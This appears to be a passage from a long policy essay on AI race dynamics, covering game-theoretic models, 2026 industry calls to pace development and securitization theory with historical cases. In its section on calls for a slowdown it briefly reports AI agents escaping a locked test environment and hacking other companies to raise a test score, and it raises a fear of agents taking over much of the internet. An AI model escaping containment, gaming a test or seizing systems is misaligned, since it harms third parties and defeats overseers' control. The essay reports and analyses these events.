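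Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known early model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In it, several teams compete to build the first superintelligence, and each chooses how much care to take. More care slows a team down but lowers the chance of disaster if that team wins. The danger can rise with the number of teams and with the enmity between them, meaning how much each would hate to see a rival win. More surprisingly, it can also rise when teams know how capable their rivals are, because a team that sees a competitor close behind has more reason to skimp on safety. The teams choose only once, so none can respond to a rival's choice. The harm from a disaster also never exceeds the benefit of winning, an assumption that later researchers dropped.

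### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

Supporters of racing usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the best humans at every kind of mental work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) traces their view to four assumptions: developers can build AGI soon, whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, national security depends on who controls it first, and rivals are racing or soon will be. On these assumptions, the competition is a prisoner's dilemma. The paper then revises the payoffs in three steps, where only their order matters, not their size.

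| Your payoff | Neither races | You race alone | Rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

A race risks preventive war, since a government that expects a rival to gain total dominance has a reason to attack first. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

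It is doubtful that any country could use AI to dominate its rivals, because it might need a lead of many generations of models, which would be hard to keep. Rivals can steal a model, train their own systems on its outputs or sabotage the data centres where it runs. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leading country might pull far ahead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case no country would dominate.

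The last row is a stag hunt, but that depends heavily on the final revision, which raises the value of mutual restraint to 5. In the row above, a country that races never does worse than one that holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value because rivals could share safety research and agree on standards, which assumes that rivals could check and enforce their agreements. Even in the last row, a government that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. They also leave out the possibility that human extinction would be far worse than defeat, which could make pausing the best choice whatever the rival does.

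### A worked example

A simplified example shows how much the decision to race depends on the severity of a catastrophe. Two equal countries each choose to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a catastrophe −C. Each country that races adds an independent 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, and a country that races alone always wins.

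| Your payoff | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| You race | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.361 − 0.2775C |

If both race, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.2775. You win in half of the cases where catastrophe is avoided, so your chance of winning is about 0.361.

If the rival pauses, racing is better than pausing when 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, which means C is below 0.35/0.15, or about 2.33. If the rival races, racing is better when 0.361 − 0.2775C is more than −0.15C, which means C is below 0.361/0.1275, or about 2.83.

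| Cost of catastrophe | If the rival pauses | If the rival races | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | race (0.70 against 0.50) | race (0.08 against −0.15) | both race |
| C = 2.5 | pause (0.50 against 0.48) | race (−0.33 against −0.38) | both race or both pause |
| C = 3 | pause (0.50 against 0.40) | pause (−0.45 against −0.47) | both pause |

Both countries always prefer mutual pausing to mutual racing. They therefore face a prisoner's dilemma below 2.33, a stag hunt between 2.33 and 2.83, and no dilemma above 2.83.

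A government for which C is 2.33 would accept up to a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe to turn certain defeat into victory. Few people would accept such odds if catastrophe meant extinction, so racing seems hard to justify on these numbers. But if each racer adds a risk of q instead of 15 per cent, the two limits become 1/(2q) − 1 and 1/(2q) − 0.5. When q is 1 per cent, the limits are 49 and 49.5. Racing is then best for any government that would accept slightly more than a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe to avoid defeat. The case for pausing therefore depends on believing that the risk is substantial.

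It also depends on each racer adding to the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe which strikes everyone cancels out when each player compares racing with pausing, so they race however terrible it would be. Suppose the total risk is 15 per cent whether one country races or both do. Against a racing rival, racing is now worth 0.425 − 0.15C and pausing −0.15C. The expected loss from catastrophe, 0.15C, is the same either way, so racing is better by 0.425 for any value of C.

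Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reach a similar result for companies. In their model, summarised by UChicago Harris (2026), firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a rival's catastrophe would hit them anyway. This reasoning applies only to a player who expects others to race. If the rival pauses, the example's sums don't change, and mutual pausing is still stable above 2.33. A second racer probably also adds some danger, since it builds another system that could escape control and puts more pressure on the first to hurry.

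### When one country is ahead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one state start with an advantage. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A state that races moves faster but accepts a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. This figure is a judgement that the team based on expert surveys. The loser's choice doesn't affect the risk, unlike in the worked example. A safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage.

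With B = 0.15/σ, the leader pauses alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/0.15 − 1

and pauses even against a racing rival if

C ≥ 0.85W(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/0.15 − 1

The laggard's conditions are the same with P in place of 1 − P. Together they produce four strategic situations.

| Situation | Stable outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | both race | each fears defeat more than catastrophe |
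| Trust | both race or both pause | each will pause only if the other does |
| Subversion | the leader pauses and the laggard races | the leader expects to win anyway, and racing is the laggard's best chance |
| Safe harmony | both pause | racing costs each more than it could gain |

If the winner takes everything (W = 1), σ is 0.1 and the rivals are equal, then according to the formulas racing is the only stable outcome when C is below about 1.6, and pausing is the only one when C is above 8.9. The wide zone between these values is one of trust. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the limits to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins. If σ is 0.1 but one side has an 88 per cent chance of winning, values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6 produce subversion, in which the leader slows down but the laggard, which has little to lose, doesn't.

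"Pausing" in this model is milder than the moratorium in the argument, because a state that pauses can still win. When two states are equal and σ is 0.1, one that pauses beats a racing rival 18 per cent of the time. Roussel and colleagues also conclude from open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes that people increasingly see loss of control as costly, which could bring a self-interested moratorium closer. Two of the team's seven members work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Public alarm may influence governments, but it doesn't show what value of C they use in their decisions.

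### When capabilities outrun safety

In the models so far, players choose once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms can change their development speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The frontier is the capability of the more capable firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

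Disaster is possible only when the frontier is above the threshold. It then arrives at a rate called the hazard, which may grow as the frontier moves further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety does.

If the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold, the model has three regions.

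| Hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | racing only |
| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | pacing, but not racing for ever |

The lower limit is the growth in profits that both firms give up if they slow down together. If the hazard is smaller than that, they would rather race. The upper limit is the growth that a leading firm gives up by slowing down alone for a while. If the hazard is greater than that, the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

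For example, suppose α is 30 per cent a year, β is 25 per cent and safety research advances at half of full speed. If the hazard is below 2.5 per cent a year, the firms can only race. If it is between 2.5 and 15 per cent, they may either race or pace. When safety research speeds up to nine-tenths of full speed, these limits fall to 0.5 and 3 per cent. Safety research therefore makes AI safer and restraint easier to sustain.

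Firms that delay a pause may later be unwilling to make one. Systems already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so they pose a state risk until safety catches up. If safety is too far behind, waiting costs the leading firm so much that it keeps racing. The firms in this model also count only their own lost profits, and they would be more willing to hold back if they gave weight to everyone else's losses.

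### What rivals can see

A firm may use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that rivals see new capabilities only after a delay L. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can race unnoticed for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival can then start racing too, but can't undo the lead.

With the figures above (g at one half) and a discount rate of 12 per cent, pacing can continue despite a delay in detecting cheating of up to about two years if the hazard is 5 per cent a year, but only about five months if it is 3 per cent. Nobody knows the real values, but in the model concealment matters most when the danger is moderate, because a very high hazard discourages cheating by itself. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside a company could shorten the delay.

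In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) earlier studied firms that cannot restart once they stop. The danger in that model comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where one more step would add more danger than profit even if its rival stood still. A monopolist would also take some risk, though usually less, so removing competition wouldn't make development safe.

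If two rival firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. Faster news rules this out but tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. The outcome also depends on trust, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, better monitoring can at first make an early stop harder to sustain, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop.

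In the 2016 model, information made the race more dangerous, partly because teams couldn't respond to it. These results suggest that what rivals learn matters. Proof that a competitor has slowed down can support restraint, while news that it has nearly caught up can encourage a race. An inspector inside a company may learn both kinds of information.

### The industry in 2026

Most of these models have two players, but it isn't obvious how many the real race has. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier. Google and xAI would make four, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba are not far behind.

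In the worked example, whether a pause holds depends on the number of countries. With C at 2.5 and two countries, a joint pause gives each 0.5, and a country that breaks it gets 0.48, so the pause holds. With ten equal countries, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so a joint pause gives each only 0.1. A country that breaks it still gets 0.48, so the pause collapses. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors similarly find that firms spend less of their resources on safety as more of them compete, and suggest that limiting the number of competitors and giving those that remain more resources may work better than restricting everyone's computing power. However, the result in *Racing to Ruin* that firms stop in time also holds for larger groups, provided that every firm can see immediately when another stops.

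The players in these models also agree about the risk. Suppose C is 5 for two governments, but one thinks racing adds a 15 per cent risk and the other thinks it adds 1 per cent. The worried government does best by pausing whatever its rival does, and the rival does best by racing. So the country that takes the danger less seriously wins the race, and better diplomacy won't help unless it changes that country's estimate.

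Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its own successors. Suppose that firms can now develop capabilities twice as fast and that safety research hasn't sped up. The limits in the example above then rise from 2.5 and 15 per cent to 7.5 and 45 per cent, so the hazard would have to be three times as high for firms to hold back. However, AI may also speed up safety research, and a wider gap between capabilities and safety may itself raise the hazard.

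Rivals and governments can't easily follow this progress, because they often learn about internal models only when a company chooses to tell them. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

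Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make restraint even harder. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the frontier. If the leaders are six months ahead and slow to half speed while the followers keep their pace, the followers catch up within a year. The followers may also slow down if they depend on training on the leaders' outputs. But nobody can recall a model after publishing its weights, so each release gives more people something to build on and makes agreements among a few companies less effective.

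Anthropic has said it never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to the software developer Willison (2026), though Amodei warned that people could use them for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

### The calls for a slowdown

The developers' statements suggest that they see a coordination problem. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. If both meant it, they are in a stag hunt, and need assurance that the other will pause more than they need the threat of punishment. But their answers didn't commit them to anything, because nobody was offering such a pause.

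On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the ability to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown. They say competitive pressure prevents any one company from slowing alone. Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but their description also fits a stag hunt, where slowing alone is a mistake too.

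A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. So a company may stop on its own, at least briefly, when its own systems cause harm.

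In September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

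His plan has three steps: first, companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees; second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress; and third, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, a credible unilateral commitment can lead competitors to slow down too. Evaluators make it easier to check whether a company is keeping its promises, but they don't slow development by themselves.

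The heads of rival companies responded within hours. Altman promised to admit evaluators, Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. The newspaper also noted that competition law might forbid companies from agreeing on a slower pace and that investors might object. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

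Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed the proposal as part of a Cold War playbook, Alberto reports. Amodei's conditions help to explain China's response. He wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These conditions may help to persuade Washington, but they would require China to accept permanent second place. A laggard in that position is close to what Roussel's team calls subversion.

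By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei was calling a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He still wanted slower progress, but was unwilling to let authoritarian states build advanced AI first or to give up its benefits. This is hard to reconcile with his answer at Davos, unless he doubts that every rival could be made to pause. It also shows that "slowing down" can mean very different things, so companies may all support it and still disagree about what pace is too fast.

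Amodei also believes that competition can improve safety, a possibility most race models leave out. In what he calls a "race to the top", companies adopt good practices because customers and potential employees prefer them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. This could work for practices that outsiders can see and that don't slow a company down much, but it is less likely to make a company give up a lead. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team assigned to work out how to control superintelligence, reportedly without ever giving it the promised fifth of the company's computing power.

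### How AI differs from the other dangers

An AI developer that caused a global catastrophe would be among its victims, unlike the owners of a coal plant. In the worked example, a country that races alone raises its own risk from zero to 15 per cent. By contrast, in Barrett's model with a wide range of possible thresholds, one country's decision changed the chance of catastrophe by only 2 percentage points. A leading AI developer therefore has a much stronger self-interested reason for caution than a typical emitter, if it believes the danger is real.

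Rivals have an incentive to race because the country or company that wins might gain enormous wealth and power from AI. By contrast, a country that starts a nuclear war can expect to be destroyed, and one that burns coal saves some money. Investors have already bet on the gains from AI, and Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the US stock market depends on expectations about it. Much of the profit would go to a few companies, while everyone would share the risk. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so they may accept dangers that the public would not.

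As with climate thresholds, nobody knows at what level of AI capability the danger begins. This uncertainty usually destroyed cooperation in Barrett's experiments, but cooperation can survive it when there are only two players. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that don't know where the threshold lies can still stop in time, because the leading firm's decision has a large effect on the odds of crossing it. However, the firms need to agree on how likely each further step is to cross the threshold, and real developers don't agree on this.

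Different parts of the AI problem may also fit different models from game theory. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how AI models behave in strategic situations, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Companies might therefore agree on safety tests long before they agree to limit how fast they develop AI.

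In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an AI version of nuclear deterrence, which they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". States could deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay superintelligence, but they see serious weaknesses. Better algorithms could eventually allow progress without huge data centres, leaving nothing obvious to attack. If companies protected their data centres against hackers, rivals could stop the work only with a missile strike, which might start a war between nuclear powers. The threat also works only if each government believes that the others would carry it out.

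### The case for speed

Some people oppose a slowdown because they think the danger is small. In the worked example, racing is the best choice at a 1 per cent risk unless a catastrophe is at least 49 times as bad as a victory is good. Others take the danger seriously but think delay would do more harm. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

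About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a third of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 20 million more deaths. If we count only people alive today, the delay would have to cut the chance of human extinction by about a quarter of a percentage point to prevent as many deaths as it caused. That is a small reduction if the risk of extinction is 15 per cent, but if the risk is 1 per cent, the delay would have to remove about a quarter of it. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction.

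Supporters of speed can also doubt that delay would reduce the risk. Researchers may need powerful models to learn how to control them, and such models can help with the research. Amodei says this is why a pause made little sense in 2023, when AI systems were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks today's models are capable enough for the extra time to be useful. If he is right, the best time to slow down is after models become informative but before they become dangerous, and nobody knows how long that period will last.

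Some people most fear that an authoritarian rival will win. In the worked example, if a government considers defeat as bad as catastrophe, C is zero and racing is always best. This position is coherent for someone who expects a Chinese victory to mean permanent tyranny. It is weaker if a country that falls behind could later catch up, and winning does not protect a country that cannot control its own AI systems.

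Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading AI companies and their profits. The companies do stand to gain from such rules, but this doesn't show that they invented the danger. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm may want rules for the whole industry because they let it spend more on safety without falling behind. In his model, rules that kept out new competitors could make the race safer as well as making the existing companies richer.

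## Security of humanity against security of the nation

A government can believe that advanced AI might kill everyone and still want to build it faster, because it fears a rival more than the technology. According to premise 5, states that recognise a common danger have a reason to cooperate. But most governments first ask what a danger means for their own country, and they may conclude that they need to beat their rivals.

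### How an issue becomes a matter of security

In 2001, road accidents killed about 42,000 people in the United States and terrorists killed about 3,000. Only terrorism led to a war in Afghanistan and new surveillance powers, so the number of deaths doesn't explain which dangers governments treat as emergencies.

In 1998, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. According to E-International Relations, they regard it as a "speech act", in which saying the words also does something, as in making a promise. It requires a speaker with some authority, something whose survival is said to be threatened (the "referent object"), and an audience that accepts the claim. In 2001, for example, American officials said that terrorists threatened the nation. Congress and most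 voters agreed, and allowed measures that they would normally have refused.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that successful securitization shows only that the speaker was persuasive, not that the threat is real. Governments can exaggerate a threat to gain power, and warnings about a real danger may persuade no one.

Macrosecuritization presents an issue as a threat to a group larger than a single nation, as when American leaders claimed during the Cold War to defend the whole free world. Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009) argues that most security politics takes place among states because states easily come to see one another as threats, while people who speak for the whole world struggle to find an audience.

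A president can ask a legislature to approve emergency measures, but humanity as a whole has no legislature. A scientist who warns of human extinction therefore has to persuade several governments separately. If each of three governments has a 70 per cent chance of accepting the warning, independently of the others, the chance that all three accept it is only about one in three.

### Sears's theory of failure

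In his doctoral dissertation, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states so often fail to act on threats to humanity. He found that states can view the same danger in two ways, either as a technology that threatens humanity and requires them to restrain themselves together, or as a rival that threatens the nation, which must get the technology first. No world authority can choose between these views, so the outcome depends on the great powers. They may agree to act if they accept that the technology threatens humanity, but if the national view prevails, they fear the rival more than the common danger.

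Sears thought three conditions decide which story prevails. The first is how stable the distribution of power is, since a country that expects to overtake its rival has little reason to accept an agreement that freezes their positions. The second is which domestic groups most influence the government, and the third is what political leaders believe about the threats.

In another paper, Sears defined great powers as states able to destroy humanity through nuclear war, climate change or AI, and counted only the United States, Russia and China. On this view, an agreement to protect humanity needs few participants, but any one of them can prevent it.

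### The Baruch Plan

His first case is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt about a post-war arms race in 1944, a year before the first atomic bomb test. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The US secretary of state then asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, to work out a policy. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led its technical advisers.

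The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 concluded that ordinary inspections would not stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and thorium, from the mines onwards, according to *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*. The authority would own and control all the "dangerous" parts of atomic energy (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). A country that wanted a bomb would then have to seize a mine or a plant, which would warn the others. The United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working.

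President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He had kept most of the report but added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Acheson and Lilienthal's committee had left enforcement out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy.

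Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks. By then six other governments had announced their support for the American plan, according to Soviet press reports relayed by the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*).

Each side wanted the other to take the main risk first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have given up its mines and its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Suppose each side gains 10 from a completed agreement, but the side that moves first loses 40 if the agreement collapses halfway. That side should accept only if it thinks the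 chance of collapse is below 20 per cent. The two governments could therefore have failed to agree even if both had wanted to abolish the bomb, though it is doubtful that either wanted to.

In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway discusses cables from Stalin's archive. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, complained that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. These would have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

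Holloway does not take this as evidence that Stalin wanted an agreement. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and a reasonable-sounding alternative helped deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked the plan.

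By the middle of 1946, the American administration had also lost whatever hope it had of an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" because mistrust and conflicting interests around the world gave both sides several reasons to refuse. Both governments then came to depend on the bomb.

The story fits Sears's theory, but it is less clear evidence against premise 5. Neither Truman nor Stalin fully accepted the warning, so their failure to agree doesn't show what governments that fully accepted it would do.

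### The Biological Weapons Convention

Sears's second case runs from 1968, when Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, to the convention of 1972, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile them. He counted the case as a success because the great powers agreed that the danger called for exceptional action.

National interest was a major reason for the ban on biological weapons. The United States ended its programme in 1969, before the negotiations were complete. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say it did so to make its adversaries less likely to acquire biological weapons. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it gave up little. The decision made the world safer, but it doesn't show that the United States put humanity's security ahead of its own.

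The convention's success is also debatable. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to his colleague, Belfield (2023) notes that the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history, the only one whose capacity approached that of nuclear weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The convention had no inspectors who might have uncovered the programme.

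*Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that treaties like the Biological Weapons Convention matter even when states violate them. Only Syria has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and scientists cannot admit to working on them. The convention may well have discouraged many smaller countries from developing them. But Sears judges success by whether states do enough to reduce the danger, and one of the two leading powers increased it after signing.

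Belfield would also have asked Sears about anti-ballistic missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit in 1972. He considers the agreement an excellent example of great-power cooperation. National survival was part of the motive here too, since each side wanted to be sure its own missiles could still get through.

### Artificial intelligence since 2014

The third case begins in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Sears classed AI as a failure because governments had treated it mainly as a source of national power.

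Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for the two stories, security of humanity and security of the nation, in 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and the press. Most statements from scientists and technical groups presented AI as a danger to humanity. Government texts varied with the institution that wrote them. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, referred to China 696 times in its 2019 report. About 11 per cent of the coded passages in that report concerned militarisation and 3 per cent concerned regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, about 2 per cent concerned militarisation and 20 per cent regulation.

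The comparison suggests that departments within a government view AI differently, and that it matters which one is in charge. The researchers acknowledge that the difference could also reflect a change of president. Their sample is small, and counting words cannot show what officials believe or will do.

Events in 2025 fitted Sears's theory well. At a Paris summit in February, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on AI that China and dozens of other countries supported. The same month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In July the White House published a plan called *Winning the Race*, and three days later China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, to be based in Shanghai. The American and Chinese governments each described a future for AI that included the wider world, with their own country in the lead.

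The record for 2026 is more mixed. In September President Trump rejected a slowdown, but the United States also announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should always remain under human control.

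Rivalry has not stopped the two governments from talking. Sears could reply, correctly so far, that talks are not enough to remove the danger. But an incident channel also serves each country's own security, much as the telephone and telegraph links of the Cold War did, so neither government has to put humanity first to want one.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give other examples of national security measures that help everyone. A government that fears biological attacks at home might require AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and this would protect other countries too. It might also make companies guard their models against Chinese spies, which would keep the models from terrorists as well. They conclude that the effect depends less on whom a government wants to protect than on which threat it has in mind. A government worried about losing control of AI may find other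 countries to work with, but one worried about losing to China will mostly see reasons to develop AI faster.

### What three cases can support

A rough reading of the history gives this comparison.

| Case | Distribution of power | Influence at home | Leaders' beliefs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1942–46 | unstable, with an American monopoly that could not last | scientists lost influence to those who wanted to keep the bomb | Truman half persuaded, Stalin unpersuaded | no agreement |
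| Biological weapons, 1968–72 | fairly stable, with both sides able to retaliate | the US defense secretary favoured giving the weapons up | Nixon saw little military use for them | a treaty, which one side secretly broke |
| AI since 2014 | unstable, with China catching up | defence bodies and companies compete with worried scientists | leaders speak mostly of winning | talks, but no limits |

All three conditions were favourable in the one case that produced a treaty and mostly unfavourable in the other two, so the cases can't show which condition matters. Three conditions, each favourable or unfavourable, can combine in eight ways, and three cases can cover at most three of them. A fourth explanation, that states give up weapons they don't much want, fits just as well. Biological weapons were less useful to a nuclear power than the atomic bomb was in 1946 or AI seems to be now.

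The theory can also become circular. If researchers infer from states' failure to cooperate that the national story prevailed, they cannot then use that story to explain the failure. They need separate evidence of what leaders thought before the outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe face a similar problem, since the Baruch Plan is a single case whose outcome one large shock might have changed. They recommend studying how people formed their beliefs and made decisions instead of relying on the outcome. Stalin's cables provide this kind of evidence, though historians still know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

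Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer an explanation based on ideas about time. A warning that a danger could end humanity implies that humanity's time may run out, but the system of sovereign states depends on the assumption that time will go on indefinitely. The warning therefore challenges that system, and officials who work within it tend to "eternalize" the danger, treating it as something humanity can live with forever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this in the debates on atomic energy in the 1940s and on climate cooperation between 1987 and 1992.

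This explanation describes attitudes to nuclear deterrence well. Officials often speak of managing nuclear risk, as if it didn't accumulate from year to year. The explanation is less helpful for understanding why some efforts succeed and others fail. The same sovereign states agreed to protect the ozone layer in 1987, and a general habit of thinking about time can't explain why they did so little about the climate in the same years. The two theories also disagree about the historical record, since Uchaev and Kvartalnov say that every attempt to treat nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity has failed, while Sears counted the agreement to prevent their spread as a success.

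### The national-security case for racing

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness". He expected AI to take over AI research within a few years and then quickly improve to superintelligence. He argued that whoever had superintelligence first would gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The United States therefore had to build it first, he wrote, and would need a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

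Aschenbrenner agrees that AI could escape control. He thinks researchers can probably solve that problem, but that they will need time at the most dangerous stage, and that only a country with a comfortable lead can pause without being overtaken. On this view, a greater danger makes the lead more valuable. He can therefore accept most of premise 1 and still reject Harari's conclusion that countries should cooperate.

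Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify Aschenbrenner's essay as a case of national securitization. The essay uses the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times. Aschenbrenner worries most that China or another adversary will steal an AI system able to do AI research, just before progress becomes explosive.

Critics who apply Sears's theory to the essay say that the essay helps create the race it describes. If Washington starts a secret project to win, Beijing has more reason to start one too. They also doubt that the leading country would use its lead to improve safety. The United States kept building the atomic bomb after it became clear that Germany was not close to having one, and in the late 1950s American politicians feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. After years of trying to stay ahead, a security establishment may not notice, or admit, that it is far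 enough ahead to slow down.

Critics find a further weakness in Aschenbrenner's assumptions about China. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, a Chinese government that understood this might attack American data centres before the project was finished. If it did not understand, it would have less reason to race. The plan therefore works best if China understands the stakes only partly, so that it competes but does not attack first.

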